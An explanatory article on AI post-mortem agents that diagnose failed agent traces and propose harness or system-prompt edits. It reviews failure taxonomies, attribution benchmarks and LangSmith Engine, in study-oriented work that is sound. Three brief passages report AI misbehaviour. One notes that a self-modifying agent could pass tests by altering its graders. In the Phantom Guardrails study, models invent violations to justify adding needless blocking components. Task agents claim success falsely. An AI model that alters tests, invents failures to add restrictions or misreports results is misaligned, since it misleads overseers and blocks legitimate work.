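# Automated post-mortem agents: diagnosing AI agent failures and proposing changes to system prompts

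## What a post-mortem agent is and what it changes

A post-mortem agent is an AI system that reads the records of another AI agent's failed runs, works out what went wrong and proposes a change to how that agent operates. The name comes from engineering, where teams write a post-mortem after an outage to establish the cause and keep it from recurring. People who build AI agents have mostly done this work by hand, reading logs and rewording instructions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and software companies began using language models for large parts of it.

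An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action such as a search or a command, gets the result, and chooses again until it stops. The *task agent*, also called the executor or target agent, is the one whose failures are being examined. The *post-mortem agent*, often called the "optimizer" or "meta-agent" in the literature, is usually an agent too, and it works from the task agent's records.

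The *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that set the model's role and rules, and the model receives it before any user request. It is part of the *harness*, everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control flow (the code that decides what runs next and when to stop). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Harness* that the term has no settled definition, and they also include permission policies and verification rules. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) divide the editable parts into four components. Context and state management determines how much of the earlier run the model still sees. Agent control sets turn limits and breaks repetitive loops. The action interface turns the model's output into commands and the results back into text. Verification and recovery runs checks before the agent may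 finish.

A *trace*, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes each step as containing the agent's reasoning, its proposed action, the action it carried out and the environment's response. A run that resolves an issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps. The trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

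### An invented example: the outdated refund policy

In this invented example, an online shop uses a support agent to answer customers. Customers have 30 days to return goods ordered before 1 March and 14 days to return goods ordered from that date on, so the shop keeps both the old and new policy documents in its knowledge base. When a customer asks about a refund, a selection rule in the harness picks one document and pastes it into the model's input. The rule ranks documents by how often staff have opened them. Staff have been opening the old policy for years, so it always ranks first.

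A customer who ordered in April asks how long she has to return her item. At step 2 of the run, the rule supplies the old document. The agent then correctly looks up her order, confirms the item and checks the delivery date. At step 9 it tells her that she has 30 days, and three weeks later the warehouse refuses her parcel.

Nothing in this trace looks like an error. Every tool call succeeded, and the model quoted its source document accurately. The wrong sentence appears at step 9, but its cause is at step 2, and the faulty rule may not appear in the trace at all. Real failures are often like this. Huo and colleagues describe agents that fail silently, where a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. Failures are harder to trace when several agents are involved, because a misrouted message or an invented fact can pass through many rounds of exchange before anyone notices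 (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*).

### Once through the loop

Shah and Kathrotia divide the work into four stages: diagnose, propose, validate, and deploy. A finer division is more useful here because a loop can go wrong partway through any stage.

First, the harness saves the trace of every run, which for the shop means thousands of conversations, nearly all of them unremarkable. Next, a person or program must find the failures. Researchers usually work with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks where a program called a verifier checks each result. The shop has no verifier for refund advice, so it learns of a failure only when a complaint arrives three weeks later. This stage also includes grouping similar failures, because a single failed run may reflect a one-off mistake that no change would prevent.

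The post-mortem agent then performs *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent, step or component that caused a failed run. The *decisive step* is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the run into a success. In the refund case that is step 2, but a post-mortem agent that reads from the end is likely to blame step 9 instead.

An attribution is a hypothesis until someone tests it. The usual test is a *replay*, which means running a recorded task again, either in full or from a chosen step, with or without a change. The post-mortem agent could insert the current policy at step 2, keep everything else the same, and let the run continue. If the task agent now answers "14 days", that supports the diagnosis. One replay proves little, because a language model's output varies and the same test can pass once and fail the next time.

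Once the diagnosis has been tested, the post-mortem agent writes an *edit*, one proposed change to the system prompt or another part of the harness. In the refund case, at least three edits are possible. The system prompt could tell the agent to make sure that the policy is current, but this would achieve little because the model sees only one document and has nothing to compare it with. The system prompt could instead state that the refund period is 14 days. Or the edit could change the selection rule to pick the policy in force on the date of the order. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that similar failures can require different fixes and that resolving one problem can expose another.

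The line about 14 days, for example, repairs the April order, but a customer who ordered in February and used to hear the correct answer of 30 days now hears 14. This is a *regression*, a task that the agent solved before an edit and fails after it. An *acceptance gate* is the rule that decides whether to keep an edit, and a sensible gate checks for regressions as well as gains. Wang and colleagues' system checks whether the target tasks improve, whether a selection of previously solved tasks stays solved, and whether the edit takes effect in the run at all. Shah and Kathrotia treat improving the harness as an optimization problem: among possible harnesses *h*, find one that maximizes the expected pass rate of a model with fixed weights, while keeping the average token cost within a budget and requiring that the gate ranks *h* above the starting harness *h*₀ or at least finds no regression.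 These approaches assume that test scores can distinguish a good edit from a bad one, which Ren (2026) disputes in *The Resolution Hypothesis*.

To learn whether the edited agent is better in general, a developer needs to test it on *held-out tasks*, which played no part in writing or selecting the edits. Papers use the term more loosely. For instance, Zhang and colleagues hide the traces of their "held-out" tasks from the model that writes edits, but use the scores on those tasks to help decide which edits to keep. Under the stricter definition, those tasks are a validation set, and gains on them may overstate how much the method helps.

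A person may then review the edit and the evidence for it. After approval, the developers deploy the new version, which produces new traces, and the loop starts over.

### Why edit text, and what a prompt edit cannot fix

The shop could in principle retrain its model. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes two complementary places to improve an agent system: the model, and the machinery between the model and its environment. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and requires many examples and a lot of computing. Partly to avoid these demands, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed written feedback in *Reflexion* as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They also valued being able to read what the agent had retained. Many developers cannot retrain their model at all, because they rent it through a programming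 interface and cannot change its weights.

Text is also quick to change. An edited system prompt takes effect on the next run, although testing it properly takes many runs. Edits are easy to undo, since a team can remove one lesson from a prompt by deleting a line. After a bad round of training, a team that has kept its old weights can go back to them, but it cannot easily remove one lesson and keep the others.

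Editing the system prompt cannot fix every failure. It cannot supply a document that the selection rule withholds, repair an editing tool that rejects valid input, or make a shell (the program that executes typed commands) keep track of its current folder. Those faults require changes elsewhere in the harness. Other failures lie in the model itself, and Shah and Kathrotia offer a way to tell the two kinds apart. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning identifies the right fix, or the model solves the task on at least one retry, but the run fails because of a tool or memory fault. If the tools worked and the information stayed intact but every attempt failed on the substance of the task, the post-mortem agent should propose no edit. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a single successful retry is weak evidence, because a model that can barely do a task will sometimes succeed by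 luck. Zhang and colleagues likewise instruct their system to leave some groups of failures alone, including those that reflect unstable outcomes or the peculiar difficulty of one task.

Shah and Kathrotia warn that instruction files accumulate contradictions when they grow by one rule per failure, and every added rule adds to the text the model must process.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Post-mortem agents vary widely in how much they do without a person. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines self-evolution by where the autonomy lies as well as by the algorithm, and this is also a useful way to sort post-mortem agents.

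At the lowest degree of automation, the post-mortem agent proposes changes and a person approves them. In Reini and Botwick's *Self-Improving Agents with CoCo*, a tutorial from the data company Snowflake, a developer builds a marketing agent with five tools and asks it hard questions to provoke failures. The developer then uses an assistant called CoCo to collect the failures from the logs, generate better instructions and score the agent again. Despite the title, the developer starts each stage. The tutorial is a vendor's guide, so it illustrates the design but isn't evidence that the design helps.

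At the second degree, software applies an edit as soon as it passes its tests, without waiting for human review. In *Self-Harness*, the system runs the task agent, groups its failures, generates several small, distinct edits, and tests each one. It merges the edits that pass into the next version and logs the rest. The same model serves as both task agent and post-mortem agent. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Meta-Harness, another 2026 system, in which a stronger outside agent improves a weaker one. Either arrangement can run with or without human approval of the edits.

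The third degree lets the post-mortem agent rewrite its own instructions or code, so a change may affect how it makes all later changes. Shah and Kathrotia's overview includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent modifies a codebase used both for ordinary tasks and for further self-modification. They expect such recursion to produce better search tools but use more compute, and they insist that the grading scripts and logs stay in read-only storage so that the agent cannot pass a test by altering it. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds systems that, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but no study that establishes reliably accelerating improvement. Huo and colleagues ask who audits the change when an agent alters its own behaviour, but they don't answer the question.

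### History: from lessons in memory to whole harnesses

The idea of improving a model's behaviour through written criticism developed in 2023. In Reflexion, published that March, an agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent then tries again with up to three of these reflections in memory. Shinn and colleagues report that the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks in AlfWorld. Because it was retrying the same tasks, the result doesn't show whether its reflections would help with new ones. Shinn and colleagues also concede that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

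Two months later, *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, a method that revises the prompt itself and needs only training data and API access to a model. ProTeGi runs a prompt on a batch of 64 examples and collects the errors. It then asks a model what in the prompt could have led to them, and asks again for a revised prompt that fixes those flaws. It scores the candidate prompts on small samples, keeps the best four, and repeats. Across four classification tasks, including hate speech and sarcasm detection, the final prompts beat the starting prompts by 15.3% on average. Each test set had only 150 examples. The tasks also involved just one question and one label, so a mistake could not have come from an earlier step.

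Most applications chain several model calls together, and *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) optimizes such pipelines. The programmer declares each module's inputs and outputs. A compiler then runs the program on a few training examples and tunes the modules to maximize a chosen score, mainly by adding worked examples from successful runs to the prompts. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) instead passes criticism backwards through the pipeline. When one model call answers a question and another evaluates the answer, TextGrad first obtains a criticism of the answer. It then uses that criticism and the original exchange to criticize the prompt, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. In a larger system, each component collects criticism from every later component that used its output. The "gradient" is a metaphor, since the method computes no derivatives, but the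 backward pass anticipates the search for a decisive step.

Later prompt optimizers, including GEPA (2025), read the traces of multi-step runs. The larger shift of 2025 and 2026 was to let optimizers change more than the prompt. *AutoSaddler* (2026) searches over prompts, tools and runtime control logic together, on the grounds that long traces often need deeper diagnosis than simple reflection. HarnessFix, the system in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026), traces a failure to particular steps and to a layer of the harness, and repairs only that layer. What needs repair also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the edits for MiniMax M2.5 made it create required output files earlier, while those for GLM-5 preserved its settings from one shell command to the next.

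With a wider choice of edits, a post-mortem agent could change the shop's selection rule, which the prompt optimizers of 2023 could not do. It could also break more things. *Harness-R1* cautions that unrestricted code edits can damage existing interfaces or produce a harness that does not run.

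## Finding failures among thousands of traces

When a conventional program tries to open a missing file, it stops with an error message that names the line responsible. An agent that gives a wrong answer, as in the refund example, usually produces no such message. A language model's answer sounds as confident when it is based on an outdated document as when it is based on a current one, and no code checks whether the answer is true. In the experiments behind *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, runs with wrong results often finished without any hard error signal. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same problem on low-code platforms such as Dify and n8n, where users build an agent by connecting ready-made components.

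*How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs*, a blog post by FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, describes a case in which one of its agents was asked for the highest closing price between mid-April and November. The first dataset the agent found covered only October, but it stopped there and reported a wrong answer. A person skimming that trace would see a question, a search, a table of prices and a reply, and could miss the error.

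In software testing, an "oracle" is a way to decide whether an output is correct. For most programs, it is a list of expected outputs. Huo and colleagues point out that such a list rarely works for agents, because one question can have many acceptable answers, and which are acceptable may depend on who is asking. Without an oracle, a team has to infer failure from indirect signals.

### The available signals and how they mislead

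A task checker comes closest to an oracle, but most production work doesn't have one. A coding benchmark, for example, runs the project's tests on the agent's finished code. A checker that looks only at the end result will still pass a run that succeeded by luck, and a single run is a noisy sample. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built a post-mortem agent that tests its own edits, and reran every validation task whose result changed after an edit. Half of the changes did not reproduce. A post-mortem agent that treats every newly failed task as evidence will therefore spend much of its time explaining random variation.

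Users do give feedback in production, through ratings, complaints and corrections. Huo and colleagues advise teams to link each report to its trace and to rank reports by frequency and business impact. But users can only report what they notice, and complaints come late. The customer with the April order would have given the 30-day answer a thumbs up, and she complained only later. A customer who is correctly told "14 days" may well give a thumbs down.

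Teams can also have a language model read the trace and judge it. FutureSearch first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the judge often accepted an agent's claim to have found the right answer, however sceptical its instructions were. The company then wrote dozens of narrow checks, such as one for hallucinations and one for misused tools, and ran them on every step. Accuracy rose, but the checks cost too much to run at scale, broke when the agents changed, and caught only kinds of failure that a person had already thought of. With Claude Opus 4.6, a single session could read the whole trace. When simply asked to review the October trace, the model still missed the error because it never checked what the right answer was. It found the error after the company gave it examples of common failures and instructions for testing hypotheses. This is one team's experience, reported without measurements.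 *MAESTRO* found that judge models given identical inputs and the same definitions of failure could still disagree about the kind of failure, which is another reason for caution about relying on any one judge.

Anomalies in the trace take less work to detect. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. These alerts catch an agent stuck in a loop, but they also fire when an agent responds sensibly to an unusual request. They miss any fault that affects every run, because a run with that fault doesn't look unusual. The shop's selection rule supplies the old policy in every refund conversation, so none of those conversations stands out.

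Finally, a team can run the same task several times and compare the answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so the team can detect a failure without knowing the right answer. Repeated runs multiply the cost, and they are awkward for tasks with side effects, such as issuing a refund. A comparison that is too strict will also flag harmless variation as failure. The method's most serious weakness is that it misses consistent errors. For example, the shop's agent would say "30 days" every time it was asked about the April order.

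### LangSmith Engine as a worked case

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, launched LangSmith Engine in May 2026. Engine is an agent that searches another agent's traces for recurring problems. Shah (2026) explains its design in a post on the company's blog, *How We Built LangSmith Engine, Our Agent for Improving Agents*.

Volume was the main difficulty. An agent could sort through about 50 traces at a time with little trouble, but production systems accumulate thousands or tens of thousands in the period under review. Even ten long traces can contain hundreds of tool calls and messages, so the main agent cannot read everything.

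Engine therefore starts from a skeleton of each trace, with one entry per turn. Each entry records the role (human, model or tool), the name of any tool, how long the turn took and how many characters it contained, but not the content. Shah's example shows a short question, a short model turn, and then three searches of the same database in a row, each returning about 2,000 characters. That could be a loop or an agent looking up three different things, so the skeleton only shows where to look.

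The main agent first sends groups of about 20 traces to *screeners*, which run in parallel on Haiku, the small model in Anthropic's Claude family. Each screener flags traces that might contain an issue worth investigating, but does not look for the cause. It can search the full trace when a skeleton looks odd. For each flagged trace, it returns an identifier, a category and a one-line reason; for the rest, it returns only a count of clean traces. User ratings and scores from model judges raise a trace's priority for screening, but neither is enough to create an issue on its own.

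The refund failure would be hard to catch this way, because a conversation that ends with "30 days" has the same roles, the same tools and almost the same lengths as one that ends with "14 days". The screener sees only the skeleton, so it has little reason to open the trace unless a complaint is already attached.

The main agent starts *investigators* for traces that look suspicious. Investigators load the full traces, read the task agent's code if the customer has connected it, and decide whether the problem is real and which traces belong together. Screeners all use the same prompt because their job never changes, but the main agent writes a new prompt for each investigation because one may require reading code and another comparing traces.

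Engine looks mainly for a fixed list of failure categories, including leaks of personal data, looping, incorrect tool arguments and missing tools. LangChain could test how well Engine detects each category before offering it to customers, and Shah argues that categories invented on the fly would be harder to evaluate and to trust. But failures outside the listed categories are easier to miss. Customers can partly compensate by describing their own priorities in a file called the Agent Overview, which Engine reads at the start of each run. Engine also updates this file based on which issues people resolve or close.

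An investigation produces an *issue*, which is a recurring failure pattern with a name, description, category, severity and the traces that serve as evidence. Engine also tries to attach two kinds of test. One is an *evaluator*, a check that should flag the same pattern in future traces. The evaluator is a short program if the trace's structure reveals the failure, or a prompt for a model judge if finding the failure requires understanding the text. Before proposing an evaluator, Engine runs it on the evidence traces and revises it if it fails to flag them. An evaluator that flagged every trace would also pass this check, so a team would want to run it on a sample of good traces too.

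The other kind of test is a *regression example*, which pairs the original input with assertions about a correct response. For the refund case, an assertion could be that the response gives 14 days for an order placed in April. LangChain prefers assertions to complete reference answers because a correct response can take many forms. A person decides whether to add each example to the permanent test set.

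Engine's main agent marks an issue as needing a fix, and a separate agent writes the fix, starting from the issue, the evidence traces and the code. In earlier versions the main agent wrote the fix too, but Shah reports that it struggled to do so reliably while scanning traces, grouping failures, writing evaluators and proposing test examples in the same pass. The second agent has a narrower job and does not have to search through thousands of traces to understand the issue. The split also gives developers a written diagnosis that they can reject before anyone builds on it.

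All of this shows how one company designed such a system, but Shah gives no figures for how many real failures Engine finds, how many of the issues it reports are false, or how many of its fixes customers accept. LangChain sells Engine, and it gives no numbers to support the claim that Engine has changed how the company improves its own agents.

### Lists of failure types

The quality of a fixed list of failure categories depends on the traces it was drawn from and the people who made it. Researchers have published two widely used lists along with their methods, so readers can see how far annotators agree and how well models can apply the categories.

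In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They began with 150 traces and used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. Six expert annotators took part, and the result was 14 failure modes in three groups. *System design* includes ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps and losing the conversation history. *Inter-agent misalignment* includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and drifting off the task. *Task verification* includes stopping too early and wrongly confirming a faulty result. The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

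Annotators tested whether the definitions were clear by labelling 15 traces independently, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the large dataset. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so an annotator who always answered "absent" would have high accuracy and a kappa of zero.

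*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a later study, found weaker agreement between people. It condensed MAST into four categories and asked three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds to choose the main one for each failed run. Even after practising on reference examples, they reached a kappa of only 0.62 (Fleiss' version, for more than two annotators). The two studies set different tasks, and 15 traces is a small sample, so the figures do not contradict each other. But a post-mortem agent must choose the main problem in a run that has several, and trained people often disagree about that choice.

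MAST's failure modes also reflect the systems that produced its traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies the list to different set-ups, notes that several modes cannot occur in a single-agent system because they require agents to communicate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Some of the failures it finds have no counterpart in MAST, while MAST modes such as loss of conversation history do not arise because MAST's version of them assumes a shared process.

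*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) moved from labelling whole runs to labelling individual steps. The team works at Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Its dataset has 148 traces: 117 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, and 31 from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software bugs. The traces use OpenTelemetry, a standard logging format that divides a run into *spans*, each covering one operation such as a model call or a tool call. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. Of the 1,987 spans, 575 contained at least one error.

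TRAIL sorts errors into three areas:

| Area | Examples of error types |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | invented facts or tool results, misread tool output, misunderstood task, wrong choice of tool, bad formatting, ignored instructions |
| System execution | incorrect tool definitions, missing access keys, rate limits, failed services, timeouts |
| Planning and coordination | lost context, needless repetition of tool calls, drifting from the goal, poor division of work between agents |

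Many execution errors announce themselves, since a rate limit or a failed login returns an error code. The reasoning errors are the silent ones.

Deshpande and colleagues gave the traces to language models and asked them to find the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11%, a measure that requires both the right span and the right category. These models date from spring 2025 and are several generations old. The traces are just as old and come from agents running on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors.

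Newer work still uses TRAIL, but its scores need careful interpretation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a judge on 143 of the traces. The judge came within two steps of the annotated error on 18% of them and never identified the exact step. Always guessing the middle step did better, identifying the exact step on 10% of the search traces and 3% of the coding traces. The judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

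Two other papers evaluate new systems on TRAIL but define its joint accuracy differently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) defines it as the share of annotated errors that a system recovers, so missed errors lower the score. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a system's reported errors that match an annotation, so false alarms lower the score. A system that reported every possible error would score perfectly on the first measure and very poorly on the second. The two scores are not comparable, and a team choosing a detector needs both.

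### False alarms

Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs fail. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs, which sounds respectable. Over 10,000 runs it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27%, are real failures. In general, if a fraction *b* of runs fail, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of the failures and *f* of the good runs, the share of flags that are real is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Good runs are so numerous here that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could flag at most 1.8% of good runs, and for 90% to be real, it could flag only 0.2%.

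The same detector would look excellent on a benchmark where half of the runs fail, because about 95% of its flags there would be real failures. TRAIL has a similar bias, since nearly three in ten of its spans contain an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark that includes entirely correct runs. The model must recognize those runs and find the first mistake in the others. This is closer to production, where nearly every trace is fine.

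Checking the flagged runs a second time helps, which is one argument for Engine's split between screening and investigation. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 162 of the 180 real failures and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so 87% of the remaining flags would be real. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because two models that read the same trace are likely to be misled by the same things.

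Searching for known bad habits also flags many successful runs, because agents often behave badly and still succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to failed and successful traces of agents that conduct investigations. The failure mode that best separated the two groups was incorrect verification, in which the agent wrongly approves a faulty result. It appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. If those rates held for an agent that fails 2% of the time, about 9% of the runs flagged for incorrect verification would be failures with Gemini 3 Flash, and about 4% with GPT-OSS-120B.

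Besides picking the wrong run, a diagnosing model can describe a failure that never happened. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Phantom Guardrails*, using a small board game they built so that they could be certain there was nothing to fix. They showed models a log of the game's moves, each marked legal or illegal. The model acted as a post-mortem agent and could add any of four components to the game-playing agent's harness, or none. One component blocked violations of a "special rule", which in this game meant illegal castling. The game's move generator cannot produce that move, and a program checked every log to confirm that no such violation was present.

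For each condition, five models reviewed four logs three times each, for a total of 60 runs. When the researchers planted a real violation, the models added the blocking component in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the log had no notable pattern, they never added it, and in 54 runs they added nothing. In the third condition, every move was also legal, but in some games a piece returned to the same square. The models added the component in 15 of these 60 runs and justified it with violations that had not occurred. One cited "repeated moves to the same position" as a likely breach, although all those moves were marked as legal in the log.

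GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 invented failures in only 12 runs, while two of the five models produced none. The 25% average is therefore specific to this mix of models. Three models added later produced two more invented failures in 36 runs.

In further tests, three changes each stopped the invention. In the first, the researchers replaced repetition, which resembles a real rule in games such as chess, with patterns that match no familiar rule, such as moves that share a column. The models then invented nothing in 180 runs. In the second, they added one sentence stating that the legality marks were authoritative and the list of rules complete, and the count fell from 15 to zero. It also fell from 15 to zero when they changed the instructions. The original prompt told the models that they were looking at failing games and should remove the failures, while the new one asked for whatever changes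 the games warranted.

Many post-mortem agents get a prompt close to that original one, since someone hands them a batch of runs and asks what went wrong. Engine's screeners are asked whether there is an issue at all, and can answer that a trace is clean. But neutral wording may not be enough when a model works in repeated rounds. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used neutral instructions in a loop that could add components but never remove them, the needless component still entered the harness in 11 of 60 runs within four rounds. When the model had to cite an actual failure that the component prevented, and the checking program had to confirm it, the component was added in none of the 60 runs.

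The experiment used one toy game and a menu of four components, and the checking program had the correct answers, which a production team does not. Over-diagnosis is also easy to measure incorrectly. In a security-themed version of the experiment, models appeared to fix non-existent problems in up to 98% of runs, but the effect disappeared after the researchers corrected flaws in the design, including cases where the models' caution had been reasonable.

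## Locating the step that caused a failure

Once a team knows that a run failed, it has to decide which part of it to repair. In the refund example, a post-mortem agent that blames step 9 will probably propose an instruction about checking dates, and the selection rule will keep supplying the old policy.

### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the problem in the form that much later work has adopted. They consider systems in which several agents take turns, with exactly one acting at each step. A mistake in a failed run is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, with every earlier step kept the same and the later steps allowed to change in response. The task is to name the agent and step of the earliest decisive mistake.

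This definition is counterfactual because it depends on a run that never took place. Several steps can satisfy it. Supplying the current policy at step 2 would have given the customer the right answer, but so would replacing the sentence at step 9 with "14 days". If we choose the earliest such step, we get step 2, which is usually the better place for a repair because everything that later relies on the document benefits too.

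The definition is less clear about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even a harmless early mistake decisive, because a run that is correct from then on will succeed. If the agents instead carry on as usual, a failure may have no decisive step. Suppose a travel-booking agent books the wrong city at step 4 and, for unrelated reasons, the wrong month at step 7. Correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, so neither step is decisive.

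Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the counterfactual partly because of such compound failures. They also argue that annotators cannot check it, because they have no guaranteed correct action to insert and cannot regenerate the rest of the run. Their definition instead covers any step whose action was wrong given what came before, that no later step corrected, and that contributed to the failure. Several steps can qualify, so both booking errors count. But annotators still have to make a causal judgment about whether an error contributed.

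The original definition also assumes that an agent is to blame. That works for teams of agents passing messages, but in the shop a harness rule chose the document at step 2, and no agent made a mistake there.

### Who&When, the first benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues published their definition with a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 failed traces from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench. For 126 of the traces, an algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each one, and none of these traces is longer than ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five specialized agents, and have up to 130 steps.

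Three experts divided the traces among themselves. For each trace, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and noted whether they were certain. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per trace. The experts read the logs but did not rerun any task with the supposed mistake corrected, so the labels rest on their judgement of whether correcting it would have changed the outcome.

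The team then tested three ways of prompting a model to find the mistake:

- *All-at-once* gives the model the whole trace and asks for the agent and the step.
- *Step-by-step* shows the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step that the model considers a mistake.
- *Binary search* asks which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step remains.

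Agent-level accuracy is the share of traces for which the model identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step. The table gives GPT-4o's scores when it did not have the correct answer to the original question, as is usual in production.

| Strategy | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-crafted system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-crafted system |
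|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step-by-step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

All-at-once was clearly the best at naming the agent at fault, which requires an overview of the conversation, but it was the worst at naming the step on both kinds of system. On the short traces, no strategy found the exact step as often as random guessing did. With the correct answer available, step-by-step rose to 25.5% on those traces and binary search to 24.0%. On the longest traces, with 93 steps or more, the accuracy of all three strategies fell close to zero.

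The all-at-once method came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of the hand-crafted system's traces. Combining it with the step-by-step method raised step-level accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step alone. In the combination, the model first named an agent from the whole trace, then examined only that agent's actions one by one. This used nearly nine times as many tokens as all-at-once.

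These scores are out of date, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted newer models on the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra named the exact step in 52% of the traces from the generated systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of those from the hand-crafted system. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the hand-crafted system's traces. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 traces from the generated systems and 28 from the hand-crafted one. In a set of 28, one trace changes a model's score by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little. The newer models may also have seen the benchmark in training, because it has been public since 2025.

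### Longer traces and fuller records

Traces in Who&When average 22 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed traces that average 156 steps, drawn from benchmarks of software repair, terminal use, travel planning, consumer services and web browsing. These averages are only roughly comparable because systems divide their logs into steps differently. The more important difference is the number of steps that follow the mistake. In LongRCA Bench, the median trace continues for 48 steps after the one labelled as the mistake, and 28% continue for more than 100.

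In the benchmark, the correct answer is the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and that no later step repaired. If one agent instructs another to do the wrong thing and the second agent complies, the instruction counts as the cause. At step 73 of one example, a lodging agent planning a two-night trip records nightly prices as totals for the whole stay. Later agents use those figures to plan and check the trip. One check finds an unrelated arithmetic error in the food and activities budget, which the agents fix, but the lodging total stays wrong. Someone reading backwards could take that correction as a sign that the budget was sound.

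With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, five existing methods found between 2.8% and 13.2% of the labelled steps on LongRCA, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as the length of their traces, so length may not explain the whole gap. RCTA, the method introduced with LongRCA, found 24.1% of LongRCA's labelled steps. Stronger judges helped somewhat. On a subset of 200 traces, RCTA scored 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Without RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% when it read each trace all at once.

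RCTA also named the responsible role in 51.1% of the full set. That is much higher than 24.1%, but always blaming the role most often at fault in each source would have scored 40.3%. A method can therefore score fairly well on agent-level accuracy with very little diagnosis.

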